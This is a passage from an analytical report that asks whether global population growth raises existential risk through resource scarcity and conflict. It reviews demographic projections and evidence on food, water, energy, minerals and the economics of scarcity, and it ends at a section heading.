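# Does Population Growth Raise Existential Risk Through Resource Pressure and Conflict?

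## The claim and the steps it depends on

The human population grew from about 1.6 billion in 1900 to more than 8 billion today, and it is still growing. Economists and demographers have argued for two centuries about how this growth affects living standards. After the Cold War, security scholars studied whether it leads to armed conflict. From about 2000, a small group of philosophers and scientists began to study existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. The claim that connects these subjects is that more people make resources scarcer, scarcity makes war more likely, and war makes an existential catastrophe more likely.

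Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and doctoral researcher at University College London when she wrote, stated the first part of the claim most carefully. Holding affluence, technology and environment fixed at any level, Kuhlemann (2018) argues that a smaller population will do less environmental damage, use up its resources more slowly and have more ways of coping with a shortage, such as moving elsewhere. A larger one will run into several shortages at once, with more competitors for what remains and more lives exposed. She also repeats a common view that water scarcity is a major driver of armed conflict, particularly in Africa. To complete the argument, a defender adds that several states own nuclear weapons, and that even a small rise in the probability of catastrophe matters when the whole future is at stake. This is the strongest form of the claim, and it does not require its defenders to believe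 that people in growing countries are wasteful, that technology stands still, or that catastrophe is probable.

Kuhlemann's comparison holds technology fixed. If population growth changes a society's technology, or the institutions that share out its water and land, the comparison is sound but does not describe what that growth does in practice.

### Four links

Written out, the argument has four links:

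1. More people: the population continues to grow.
2. More resource pressure: the extra people raise demand for land, water, food, energy or minerals faster than supply rises, and the result is higher prices, depletion or shortage.
3. More conflict: that pressure makes organised violence more likely, either within states (civil conflict) or between them.
4. More existential risk: the additional conflict raises the probability of an existential catastrophe.

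The rest of the report calls this sequence the pathway. Its strength depends on multiplication. Economists use the word elasticity for the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one per cent change in another. Suppose population grows by *g* per cent. Let *a* be the elasticity of resource pressure with respect to population, *b* the elasticity of conflict with respect to resource pressure, and *c* the elasticity of existential risk with respect to conflict. Then, roughly,

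rise in existential risk (in per cent) ≈ *g* × *a* × *b* × *c*

If population grows by 20 per cent and the three elasticities are, to use invented values, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, then resource pressure rises by 10 per cent, conflict by 2 per cent and existential risk by 0.2 per cent. An existential risk of 10 per cent per century would become 10.02 per cent. If any one of the elasticities is zero, the whole product is zero, so even extensive evidence on, say, groundwater depletion cannot settle the question alone. The formula is only a sketch because it treats every response as smooth, while most of the damage from an aquifer running dry may come at once.

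The steps also have to involve the same kind of conflict. Scarcity might make small rebellions more common, and a war between nuclear powers might endanger everyone, but the claim could still fail because the kind of conflict that scarcity produces may not be the kind that threatens humanity.

Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, raised a related difficulty in a 2020 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He was discussing whether climate change and a pandemic might together do what neither would do alone. If two independent events each have a one in 100 chance of happening, the chance of both is only one in 10,000. Such combinations are likely enough to worry about only if one event makes the other much more likely. The pathway relies on that kind of dependence, so its defenders have to show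 how strong it is. Robert Wiblin, one of the interviewers, suspected that people are drawn to stories in which several things go wrong because each added detail makes the story more vivid, though also less probable.

### What counts as existential

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gave the field its basic definition. It sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. An existential risk is global and allows no recovery. It would either destroy the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Bostrom's historical example is all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose consequences might have lasted long enough to qualify.

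A global catastrophe does serious damage worldwide, but humanity could recover from it. Bostrom placed a world war fought with conventional weapons in this category. He also held that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be existential. Researchers disagree about where a global catastrophe begins. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) lists several thresholds. One is 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another is the death of 10 per cent of the world's population, or 800 million of the 8 billion people alive. The Second World War killed tens of millions, so it would meet the first threshold but not the second.

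Great-power war, or war between the militarily strongest states, is the standard example of a risk factor, a condition that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord proposed measuring a risk factor by asking how far total existential risk would fall if the factor were removed from the coming century. He guessed that removing great-power war would reduce the total by about a tenth. Risk factors overlap, so their shares need not add up to the whole. Ord was wary of his own concept because almost anything people already care about can be presented as a risk factor if nobody asks how large its effect is.

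If population growth matters to existential risk at all, it does so as a risk factor. The birth of another billion people would not itself be an extinction event, so the importance of growth depends on how much it changes the probability of some other catastrophe.

That measure leaves out most of what people ordinarily mean by important. Bostrom lists the Black Death and both world wars among disasters that did not determine the long-term fate of the species. A cause can shorten millions of lives, or keep a region poor for generations, and add almost nothing to existential risk. So even if the pathway is weak, rapid population growth could still be bad for the people living through it.

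### Size, growth and consumption

Ord's button is hard to apply to population because it is unclear what the button would remove. People who worry about population may mean the number of people, how fast that number is rising, or how much each person consumes.

Kuhlemann insists that sustainability depends on absolute population size. A population can stop growing at a level far too large for its resources, so she does not consider a "stable" population a safeguard. She compares humanity to someone who lives off a bank account of unknown size and withdraws more than the interest. The account may last a long time, and the owner may come to believe it will never run out, but the withdrawals are unsustainable from the start, and each year leaves less room for a bad surprise. A falling growth rate does little to reassure her, because the rate can fall while the number of people added each year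 stays the same. Adding 80 million people in a year is 2 per cent growth in a world of 4 billion and 1 per cent in a world of 8 billion.

Growth rates matter for a different reason, which is that a government whose population is rising quickly must keep building schools, hospitals and water systems just to maintain the same level of service. Kuhlemann concedes that this is an independent problem. Kolk, Arrhenius and colleagues (2022) likewise argue in *Global population growth*, a policy paper from the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, that the danger lies in a population growing faster than societies can adapt. On that view, reaching 10 billion people over two centuries would be easier to manage than reaching 10 billion over one.

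Environmental scientists account for consumption per person with an identity called IPAT, in which impact equals population times affluence (consumption per person) times technology (the damage done per unit of consumption). If population rises by a quarter while consumption per person doubles and technology stays the same, impact rises to two and a half times its original level, and most of the rise comes from consumption. Because the identity is true by definition, it cannot be used to tell whether a change in one term causes a change in another. The two camps dispute one such effect, whether population growth leads to better technology.

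Which countries look responsible also depends on the quantity a writer chooses. Kolk and colleagues expect most population growth to occur in low-income countries, but they attribute most of the harm from unsustainable consumption over the next several decades to people in high-income and upper-middle-income countries. In *Global risks and population policy*, Kovic, Rauchfleisch and Caspar accept that fewer people would, in principle, reduce global risks. But they argue that a policy designed for the greatest effect would also have to target rich Western nations, whereas the debate concentrates on developing ones.

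An argument for the pathway can easily switch from one of these quantities to another between steps. Arguments about depletion rely mainly on the size of the world population, arguments about civil conflict rely mainly on rapid growth in poor countries, and the existential danger comes largely from rivalries among a few heavily armed states. A defender of the pathway has to explain how fast growth in the Sahel, for instance, would help bring nuclear powers to war.

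### From Malthus to the security debate

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, published the founding argument in 1798. He argued that unchecked population grows by multiplication, while food production grows only by addition. If both start at 1, then over four periods population goes 2, 4, 8, 16 while food goes 2, 3, 4, 5, and food per head falls to less than a third of what it was. Fewer births or more deaths must therefore stop the growth before food per head falls below subsistence. Better farming brings relief only until population catches up. In the core of this argument, which economists now call the Malthusian mechanism, population growth that outpaces productivity lowers income per head and raises the value of scarce land and resources.

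Malthus treated war as one of several causes of death that limit population. Later writers gave it a much larger role, as Henrik Urdal describes in *Defusing the Population Bomb* (2005). Around 1970, a wave of authors he calls neo-Malthusians predicted that population would soon exceed the resource base and bring hunger, environmental destruction and violent conflict. Paul Ehrlich's forecast of mass famine is the best known of these predictions. Neo-Malthusian writing focused more on violence in the 1990s, when security analysts were looking for new sources of instability after the Cold War. The most influential school, led by Thomas Homer-Dixon at the University of Toronto, held that scarcity could contribute to violence in developing countries when it combined with environmental degradation and unequal wealth.

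The security writers added fresh water, forests and fisheries to Malthus's concern with food, and the outcome they described was organised violence rather than misery. Misery follows almost automatically from too little to eat, but organised violence also requires leaders, recruits, weapons and a government too weak or too predatory to prevent it. The violence they had in mind was mostly local. In his statistical work, Urdal counts an armed conflict once it causes at least 25 battle deaths in a year. Linking such conflicts to human extinction takes a further argument, which the security writers of the 1990s were not trying to supply.

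### Who holds what

Kuhlemann takes the most alarmed position, calling overpopulation the most neglected and pervasive global catastrophic risk in *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit* (2018). She divides such risks into "sexy" ones, which include many of those commonly regarded as existential, and "unsexy" ones. In a Cambridge talk, *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks* (2019), she explained that unsexy risks get less money and attention because they are complex and creep up slowly, so people play them down or relabel them as something else. Her explanation of the neglect is plausible, but it does not establish how large the neglected risk is. She also gives less weight to the decades that a slow risk allows for adaptation. Her case does not rest on extinction. She doubts that existential risks are so much more pressing than other global catastrophic risks, and someone who shares that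 doubt has less reason to care whether the pathway's final link holds.

Kolk and colleagues are more cautious and give the pathway limited support at best. They call population growth an existential risk only "in a weak sense", meaning that a large population may interact with other dangers, above all ecological collapse, and so contribute to the loss of humanity's long-term potential. They are treating it as a possible risk factor. They say it is not an existential risk in the strict sense, which they tie to the premature extinction of intelligent life. (Bostrom's definition also covers the permanent loss of potential, so their strict sense is narrower than his.) They do not expect population growth by itself to threaten the food supply or current civilisation. They mention conflict in one sentence, as a political problem that may follow if a growing share of the world's people live in the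 poorest countries, and they do not estimate its size.

Resource optimists reject the link from population to scarcity. Urdal reports their case that most natural resources are not really scarce globally, that people adapt when some become scarce, and that crowding can encourage innovation, and with it economic development and peace. The optimists also dispute the link from scarcity to conflict, arguing that people fight to seize abundant, valuable resources rather than scarce ones. In *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?*, Ord (2014) sympathizes with part of this case, complaining that discussions of population often focus on the costs of additional people and ignore the benefits.

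Many conflict researchers doubt that scarcity leads to violence. Urdal compared countries from 1950 to 2000 and found that population growth, land scarcity and urbanisation had little effect on where domestic armed conflict broke out, with a partial exception in the 1970s. His results favoured neither optimists about scarcity nor their opponents. He acknowledged that data from within countries might reveal local effects that national averages hide. On the evidence he had, he judged security a poor reason for trying to slow population growth, and thought it might draw attention away from better reasons, such as women's education and reproductive health.

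## How many more people to expect, and where

The world had 8.2 billion people in 2024, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. The Economics Observatory, a British website where economists explain research, notes that growth peaked at more than 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has slowed steadily since. The UN and several independent forecasters now expect the population to peak this century, but they disagree about whether it will grow by closer to one billion people or two before then. That difference is large for any argument about the danger of each additional billion.

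### Four projections

Most writers quote the UN's central projection, the medium scenario, in which the population peaks at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. These figures are from the 2024 edition, which is still the flagship report on the website of the United Nations' *Population Division*. A new edition was due in July 2026, but the UN has postponed it until 2027, partly because of cuts to foreign aid, according to *World Population Day 2026 offers little cheer* (2026), an article by The Overpopulation Project, which campaigns for smaller populations.

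The US Census Bureau's latest report projects that the world's population will grow from 8.13 billion in 2025 to 10.23 billion in 2060, according to Axios' *Historic first* (2026). That would bring it close to the UN's projected peak about 25 years earlier than the UN expects. The projections in the bureau's *An Aging World* end in 2060, so they don't show when the population would peak.

Samir KC, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), has extended a set of scenarios that climate researchers use, so that they run to 2300 instead of 2100. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes a central scenario in which population peaks around 2080, falls 2.4 per cent by 2100 and declines to about 4.2 billion by 2300. Its percentages imply a peak of roughly 10.2 billion, close to the UN's projected peak.

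The lowest forecast comes from *Terra Incognita*, a paper that Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and Patrick Norrick of Northwestern University circulated in August 2026. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056 if current trends continue, according to the news account *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*. The Census Bureau's figure for 2060 is more than a billion higher.

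### Why the totals differ

Part of the dispute concerns births that have already happened. Demographers summarise these in the total fertility rate, the number of children an average woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. The replacement level is the rate at which a population without migration keeps a constant size in the long run. *The world's birthrate may already be below replacement level*, in the Washington Examiner, quotes Fernández-Villaverde's calculation of this level for Britain. Parents there have 1.06 boys for every girl, so women need 2.06 children on average to have one daughter each. About 98 per cent of girls reach childbearing age, so the replacement level is 2.06 divided by 0.98, or 2.1. In poorer countries a smaller share of girls survive to that age, and in some of them selective abortion raises the proportion of boys born, so the replacement level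 for the whole world is nearer 2.2.

The UN's medium scenario puts world fertility at 2.23 births per woman in 2026. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put it at no more than 2.19, because they think international statistics lag behind the recent fall. In 37 countries with recent data, they found about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent (Aris, 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). The UN estimated 705,000 births in Colombia, but the national statistics agency counted 510,000. South Korea had 230,000 births in 2023, when the UN had predicted 350,000 (Thompson, *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*).

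These are good reasons to distrust the UN's figures for countries that register births well. They are weaker reasons in sub-Saharan Africa, where many countries have no reliable registers. The two economists also warn that the error in the statistics may be larger than the few hundredths of a child per woman in dispute, so nobody can yet say which year the world fell below replacement, though Fernández-Villaverde himself told Thompson he was "pretty sure" it was 2023.

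A gap of 0.04 children per woman is far too small to explain a difference of 1.3 billion people. Fernández-Villaverde replies, correctly, that small differences accumulate over half a century. But his forecast is close to the UN's low scenario, which peaks at 8.95 billion in 2053 and, according to the Pew Research Center, assumes half a child fewer per woman than the medium scenario. Correcting the current figures accounts for less than a tenth of that half child, and the rest has to come from further declines in fertility.

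The larger disagreement is therefore about how fast fertility will keep falling. The world rate fell from 3.3 children per woman in 1990 to 2.3 in 2024. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) reports that the UN does not expect it to drop below 2.1 until around 2050. That would be roughly a fifth of the earlier pace. Some of the slowdown is because African women, who have more children than the world average, are becoming a larger share of the world's mothers. This holds the average up even while their own fertility falls.

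Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick see little sign that the fall in fertility is slowing within countries. They fitted a statistical model to data from 1950 onwards for 236 countries and territories, separating each one's own trend from the movement common to all of them. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, 219 of the national trends are negative, with "not one leveling off". Expecting these trends to continue is still an extrapolation. They offer only a conjecture about the cause, that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none, and it is hard to predict where a trend will stop without knowing its cause.

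Forecasters also disagree about whether low fertility will recover. For countries whose populations have already peaked, UN demographers assume a gradual rise to 1.4 births per woman by 2100. They base this on 39 countries where fertility fell below 2 and later rose for at least ten years. In *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse Than You Think*, Pielke (2025) quotes both the assumption and Fernández-Villaverde's view that it "does not make a lot of sense".

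*The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) provides the best evidence against a recovery. It distinguishes births in a given year from the number of children women have over their lives. If women postpone a first child from 25 to 30, the annual rate dips while they wait and recovers afterwards, even though family size has not changed. Geruso and Spears find that low birth rates have not rebounded anywhere when measured by lifetime births, so some of the recoveries behind the UN's assumption may be changes in timing. Even so, the assumption probably slows the decline after the peak more than it raises the peak, because a rate of 1.4 is far below replacement and the countries concerned hold only 28 per cent of the world's people.

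The UN's 2024 projection for the population in 2100 is 700 million lower than the one it made a decade earlier, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024). O'Sullivan (2023) had argued in *Demographic Delusions* that growth was exceeding most projections. The recent birth counts and the UN's revisions together make a peak somewhat below 10.3 billion more likely than one above it. A peak as low as 9 billion would also require rapid fertility declines in the African countries where the data are weakest.

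### How sure the forecasters are

The UN estimates an 80 per cent chance that the world's population will peak before 2100, up from about 30 per cent ten years earlier. Such a large change is a reason to doubt that the estimate is precise.

*Humanity after the peak* (KC, 2026) projects world population under four scenarios. The central one assumes that fertility settles at 1.75 children per woman, and KC also tests 1.5 and 2. The largest total is 1.6 times the smallest in 2100 and 16 times the smallest in 2300, when the totals range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion people. None of these are extinction scenarios, as KC points out, though a shrinking population might produce fewer new ideas.

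The Census Bureau gives a single figure, 10.23 billion, with no range. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also give a single path, but with warnings. They expect fertility to settle near 1 in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe, but they write "We do not know" about whether it will recover.

### Why growth continues after fertility falls

Fertility is already close to replacement, but all four projections show the population rising for decades because large young cohorts are still reaching childbearing age. This continued growth after fertility falls is called demographic momentum.

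A population can keep growing for decades after fertility falls to replacement level if earlier growth has left it with more young people than old. In a hypothetical country, everyone lives to 90 and has children at 30. Each generation has been larger than the last, so the country has 30 million people under 30, 20 million aged 30 to 59 and 10 million aged 60 or more. Couples then start having just enough children to replace themselves. Over the next thirty years, the 10 million oldest people die and the 30 million youngest have 30 million children, so the population rises from 60 million to 80 million. Thirty years after that, it reaches 90 million, 50% more than at the start, and stays there.

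If couples instead have a quarter fewer children than that, about 1.6 per woman, the country still grows at first:

| Years after the change | Population at replacement fertility (millions) | Population at a quarter below replacement (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 30 | 80 | 72.5 |
| 60 | 90 | 69.4 |
| 90 | 90 | 52.0 |

The smaller families reduce the total by 9 per cent after thirty years, 23 per cent after sixty and 42 per cent after ninety.

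The United Nations attributes 79 per cent of population growth to 2054, about 1.4 billion people, to today's youthful age structure. It means that growth would continue even if fertility fell to replacement level. Calling this growth "locked in", as writers often do, is too strong, because momentum adds less if fertility falls well below replacement. That is how Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick can forecast an increase of under a billion.

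Longer lives also add to the total. The U.S. Census Bureau's *By 2060, U.S. Population Will Be Younger Than Almost Half the World’s* (2026) projects that people aged 65 and over will account for more than half of the growth to 2060, about 1.15 billion people. Everyone who will be in that age group in 2060 is already over 30, so future birth rates cannot affect its size.

Voluntary changes in family size therefore affect world population slowly. In the UN's low scenario, where women in every country have on average half a child fewer than in the medium scenario, the world has about a billion fewer people in the mid-2050s. Few family-planning programmes could have an effect close to that size. The Overpopulation Project estimates that the end of American aid to one large provider, MSI, could lead to 2.6 million additional births between 2025 and 2028, compared with about 135 million births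 worldwide in a single year. Contraception may matter greatly to the women who lose access to it, and its effect on population can compound over several generations, but it can do little to change the size of the world population in the next thirty years.

### Where the growth falls

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 1.3 billion people. Wilton Park's *Demographic trends and why they matter* (2025) reports that in the UN's medium scenario, the region will have 2.1 billion by 2050 and 3.3 billion by 2100, an increase of 2 billion. The world as a whole also gains about 2 billion between 2024 and 2100, so growth and decline everywhere else roughly cancel out.

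According to UNECA, the UN's economic commission for Africa, eight countries will supply more than half of world population growth to 2050. Five of them are African: the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Tanzania. The populations of Angola, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Niger and Somalia will each double between 2024 and 2054 (UN Geneva, 2024). Their populations are also very young, which some researchers link to civil conflict.

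The forecasts are also least certain for Africa. The UN's 95 per cent range for sub-Saharan Africa in 2100 runs from 2.7 billion to 4.5 billion. The Pew Research Center reports that the whole continent would have 5.2 billion people if women averaged half a child more than in the medium scenario, and 2.7 billion if they averaged half a child fewer. That 2.5 billion gap is larger than the increase the UN expects for the whole world. Better data may be slow to arrive because many poor countries rely on household surveys to measure fertility, and aid cuts are likely to make those surveys less frequent.

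High consumption is mostly elsewhere, in the richer countries that Kolk and colleagues single out. The United States is a partial exception, because it is rich and its population is still growing. The UN expects that population to rise from 344 million to 421 million by 2100 (Nater 2024, *New UN population projections*). Those 77 million extra people are far fewer than Africa's extra 2 billion, but they will probably consume far more per head.

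Nine states have nuclear weapons, and none is in Africa. They are the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. China and Russia have passed their peak populations, but India and Pakistan are still growing. The UN expects resource demand to rise in South Asia as well as in sub-Saharan Africa, so South Asia is the clearest case of population growth, rising resource demand and nuclear weapons in the same region. India's fertility is below replacement, though, and much of its remaining growth comes from its young age structure. Population growth in Africa could raise the risk of nuclear war only indirectly, through food markets, migration or the involvement of outside powers.

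### The additional billions

The projections start from slightly different counts and end at different dates, so the increases below are approximate.

| Projection | Population and date | Additional billions |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations, medium scenario | 10.3 billion at a peak in the mid-2080s | 2.1 from 2024 |
| IIASA, central scenario | Roughly 10.2 billion at a peak around 2080 | About 2 from 2024 |
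| Axios, from Census Bureau figures | 10.23 billion in 2060, with no peak given | 2.1 from 2025 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | About 9 billion at a peak around 2056 | 0.8 from 2024 |

These projections put *g*, the population growth in the pathway's formula, between about 10 and 26 per cent.

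## How extra people add to resource pressure

Another billion people would add about 12 per cent to the 2024 population of 8.2 billion. If average consumption per person stayed the same, demand for food, water, energy and metals would also rise by about 12 per cent. Demand could rise by much less or much more, because people in different countries consume very different amounts and producers change their methods when something becomes scarce.

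### Population, affluence and technology

The usual accounting starts from the IPAT identity, I = P × A × T, which Paul Ehrlich and John Holdren published in 1972. Suppose population (P) rises by 12 per cent, affluence (A) doubles and better technology halves the impact per unit of output (T). Impact (I) then rises by 12 per cent, since 1.12 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.12. Impact would have stayed flat if population had not grown, but also if affluence had grown by 79 per cent instead of 100, so the rise cannot be attributed to population alone.

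Real figures resemble the invented ones. *Climate change and optimum population* (Greaves 2017) uses climate-panel figures showing that between 1970 and 2010 the world's population grew by 87 per cent and average income per head by 103 per cent. On their own, these increases would have multiplied greenhouse gas emissions by 3.8. Emissions actually rose from 27 billion to 49 billion tonnes a year, a factor of 1.8, so emissions per unit of output must have fallen by about half. Population and income growth contributed about equally to the rise in emissions, and technology offset slightly more than either one added.

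Emissions per person vary widely with income, so the world average is a poor estimate for any particular billion people. People in low-income countries each emit roughly 0.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and people in high-income countries roughly 10 tonnes. The whole world emits about 38 billion tonnes a year.

| The extra billion consume like | Tonnes of CO₂ per person per year | Rise in world emissions |
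|---|---|---|
| People in low-income countries | 0.3 | Under 1% |
| The average person | 4.6 | 12% |
| People in high-income countries | 10 | 26% |

Most of the coming population growth will be in sub-Saharan Africa, so the first row is the better guide to the next few decades. It should become a worse guide over time because many people in poor countries will become richer.

The identity's main flaw is that its terms influence one another. Parents with fewer children may earn and spend more, which raises A as P falls. Greaves points out that people produce technical progress, so T also depends partly on P. A population 10 per cent smaller therefore need not have 10 per cent less impact, even though the identity seems to imply that it would.

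The philosopher Philip Cafaro accepts that consumption and technology (A and T) can change. But in *A new definition of global overpopulation, explained and applied* (2026), he argues that we should judge population against their present levels, because no society has yet shown that it will restrain either. His caution about promises is sensible, but assuming present levels is less sensible as a forecast, given that emissions per unit of output halved in forty years. He is right, though, that total emissions still rose.

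### Soft and hard limits

People who argue about how many humans the Earth can feed are often talking about different limits. Ord distinguishes a soft limit, the population at which present practices stop working, from a hard limit, which no available technology or policy would let us safely exceed. His example is food. Farmers already use most of the world's arable land and grow only slightly more than people need, so the soft limit looks close. But raising animals for meat uses land very inefficiently, and a world that ate less meat could feed many more people from the same fields.

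In a 2020 study that Cafaro criticises, Gerten and colleagues estimated that present farming could give 3.4 billion people a sufficient diet without breaching environmental limits, and that reformed farming could feed 10.2 billion. The reforms include better-managed irrigation, less waste, less meat, and moving cropland out of the regions richest in wildlife. By this estimate, humanity passed the lower limit decades ago, and the result has been environmental damage instead of hunger. The higher figure is almost exactly the peak population that the UN projects, and reaching it would require nearly all the reforms to work. Cafaro calls it imprudent to make the food supply depend on them when slower population growth would leave fewer people to feed.

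Ord also worries that people may fail to coordinate even where they could pass a soft limit safely. In a food shortage, people in rich countries might pay more for meat rather than give it up. Feeding grain to animals would raise its price, and people in poor countries could starve even though the world had enough to feed them. Ord thinks one could call this overpopulation, but could equally call it shocking selfishness, since even a world of two people would count as overpopulated if the stronger one demanded everything.

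This failure to coordinate matters more to the pathway than the physical limit on food. Every population forecast in the previous section is well below the number of people the Earth could physically feed, but in each case governments would still have to decide who eats what and who pays for it.

### Food

Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* in 1968 by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was lost. He wrote that "hundreds of millions of people will starve to death" in the 1970s and 1980s, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Terrible famines did occur in those decades, but they killed far fewer people than he predicted, and the death rate fell.

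Ehrlich failed to account for the green revolution, in which farmers combined new high-yield cereals with irrigation, fertiliser and pesticides and harvested far more wheat per hectare. He treated a soft limit on food production as a hard one, though Ord allows that the disaster might have happened if farming had stayed as it was.

The Danish economist Ester Boserup argued in *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965) that denser populations lead farmers to use more intensive methods. Villagers with plenty of land might crop a plot for two years and then leave it fallow for eighteen while the soil recovers, so that a tenth of their land is growing food at any time. If the village's population grows, they can cut the fallow to two years, so that half the land is growing food. To stop yields collapsing, they must then weed, manure, plough and perhaps irrigate, which they had no reason to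 do when land was plentiful. The village gets much more food per hectare, but it may get less per hour of work, at least at first.

Boserup's mechanism answers Malthus only in part, because it explains how a denser population can avoid hunger but does not show that anyone becomes better off. The mechanism also takes time, and farmers need secure use of the land before they will invest in it. The green revolution only partly fits her account. The new seeds came from research stations rather than crowded villages, although fear of famine was one reason governments and foundations paid for the research.

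Since about 2000 the world's area of farmland has hardly changed, while the population has grown by some 2 billion. Grain prices jumped in 2007–08, 2010–11 and 2022. Population growth of around 1 per cent a year is too steady to explain the timing of those jumps, but it can leave less grain to spare when a harvest fails or a war closes a port.

Population probably drives demand for food more than for anything else in this section. The average calorie supply in rich countries is less than twice that in poor ones, whereas carbon emissions differ by a factor of thirty. Affluence affects demand for food mainly through diet, because people move from starchy staples towards meat and dairy products as their incomes rise. Some of these products take 50 to 100 times as much land as plant-based alternatives, according to an editorial in The Journal of Population and Sustainability (2026). The editorial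 cites a study by Schlesier and colleagues (2024), which found that feeding 10.4 billion people within environmental limits would require a largely plant-based diet. The editorial also suggests that changing what people eat may be at least as hard as changing how many children they have.

### Fresh water and energy

Crops and livestock use nearly three-quarters of the fresh water available to people, according to an assessment by the UN's biodiversity panel that Cafaro quotes. Extra people therefore add to the pressure on water mainly by increasing demand for food. How much water each of them needs depends more on what they eat and how farmers irrigate it than on how much water they use at home.

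Water is much harder to move than food. A country short of wheat can buy it from another continent, but nobody ships enough water to irrigate a province, so shortages depend on local supply and use. For decades, farmers in parts of northwest India, northern China and the American plains have pumped groundwater faster than rain replaces it. Only some of these places have growing populations, but all of them have irrigated farming, much of it for buyers elsewhere. Water scarcity can therefore be severe in places where population growth has little to do with it. But in a dry region with a fast-growing population, such as the Sahel, each person's share of a river with a fixed flow halves when the population doubles.

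Energy demand follows income much more closely than population size, as the emissions table suggests. Energy supply is also less fixed than it once seemed. Fossil fuels are finite, but a larger population would not deplete sunlight, and the cost of collecting solar energy has fallen sharply. According to the Journal of Population and Sustainability, which is broadly sympathetic to concern about population, much of Africa might now skip fossil fuels for most of its development, so emissions from population growth there may be substantially lower than earlier projections assumed. Ord notes that cheap clean energy would also relax several other limits. For example, desalinating seawater and making nitrogen fertiliser are mostly problems of energy.

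### Minerals and the famous bet

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged critics of population growth to bet on the price of any raw material they liked. Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and worked out how much of each metal $200 would buy. If those amounts cost more in 1990 after correcting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's group would pay it.

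Over the decade the world's population grew by more than 800 million, and the real price of all five metals fell. According to Meadows, Ehrlich owed $576.07. Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or insight?*, put the fall at 36 per cent. The two figures agree, because after ten years of inflation the original $1,000 had become nearly $1,600, and $576 is about 36 per cent of that. Ehrlich was unpersuaded, and compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says things are going well as he passes the tenth floor.

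Simon's victory depended a good deal on the dates of the bet. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, checked the same five metals from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won most such bets, and by a wide margin. Their series ends during a commodity boom, which favors Ehrlich. The data scientist Hannah Ritchie compared prices decade by decade up to 2022 and found that Simon would have won in some decades and Ehrlich in others. Econlib reports that she found the five prices ended the whole period close to where they began. Nickel is typical, and Marketplace's *Scarcity vs. innovation* (2025) describes its real price as relatively unchanged since 1900.

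These findings are compatible, because a price can rise in most decades and still end where it started if its falls are steeper than its rises. The century-long result is more reliable, since price changes over ten years mostly reflect booms and recessions, and it fits neither man's position well. Population grew roughly fivefold with no lasting rise in the price of these metals, which is evidence against Ehrlich's view. But the metals did not become steadily cheaper either, contrary to what Simon's more enthusiastic followers tend to assume.

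Population size is a poor guide to demand for metal. China uses more than half of the world's refined copper, although its population is shrinking. Demand from electric grids, vehicles and batteries could cause shortages of particular minerals that last for years, because new mines take so long to open, but those shortages would be much the same if the population stopped growing.

### What scarcity costs the average person

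Metals are only part of what nature supplies, so a broader test is the share of all income that goes to the owners of natural resources. If people were close to starving for lack of farmland, they would spend nearly everything they had on food, and most of that money would go to landowners. Where food is easy to grow, landowners earn comparatively little from their fields.

The economist Kevin Kuruc estimates that this share has been between 2.5 and 7.5 per cent of world income over the past 50 years. In the United States it is now below 1 per cent. Kuruc (2026), in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated*, uses the world figure to calculate that a 1 per cent smaller population would have about 0.05 per cent more income per head.

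The simplest model that gives this answer has total output depending on a fixed stock of resources and on labour, with resource owners always receiving a share *s* of income. Output per person is then proportional to

population^(−*s*)

With *s* at 0.05, the Malthusian mechanism still operates, but its effect is very small. The population growth of 10 to 26 per cent projected in the previous section would lower average income by roughly 0.5 to 1.2 per cent, which is less than world income per head usually grows in a year.

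The same model gives a different result for the land than for the average person. Rent per hectare rises by 0.95 per cent for every 1 per cent of population growth, so land becomes much more valuable and much more worth fighting over. That makes *a*, the elasticity of resource pressure in the pathway's formula, nearly 1 where the supply of a resource is fixed and nobody improves how they use it. Long-run metal prices suggest a value near zero where producers can respond. Most resources fall in between, with farmland and water in poor, dry places towards the upper end.

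World averages are misleading here as well. In a country where most people farm, landholding might account for 30 per cent of income (an invented figure). If the population then doubled, as the UN expects Niger's to by 2054, income per head would fall by 19 per cent unless farming improved. It would fall by only 3 per cent if landholding's share of income matched the world average. Kuruc is writing mainly about rich countries, and his reassurance is weakest where populations are growing fastest. He also declines to extend it to a world population much larger than today's.

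### Damage that has no price

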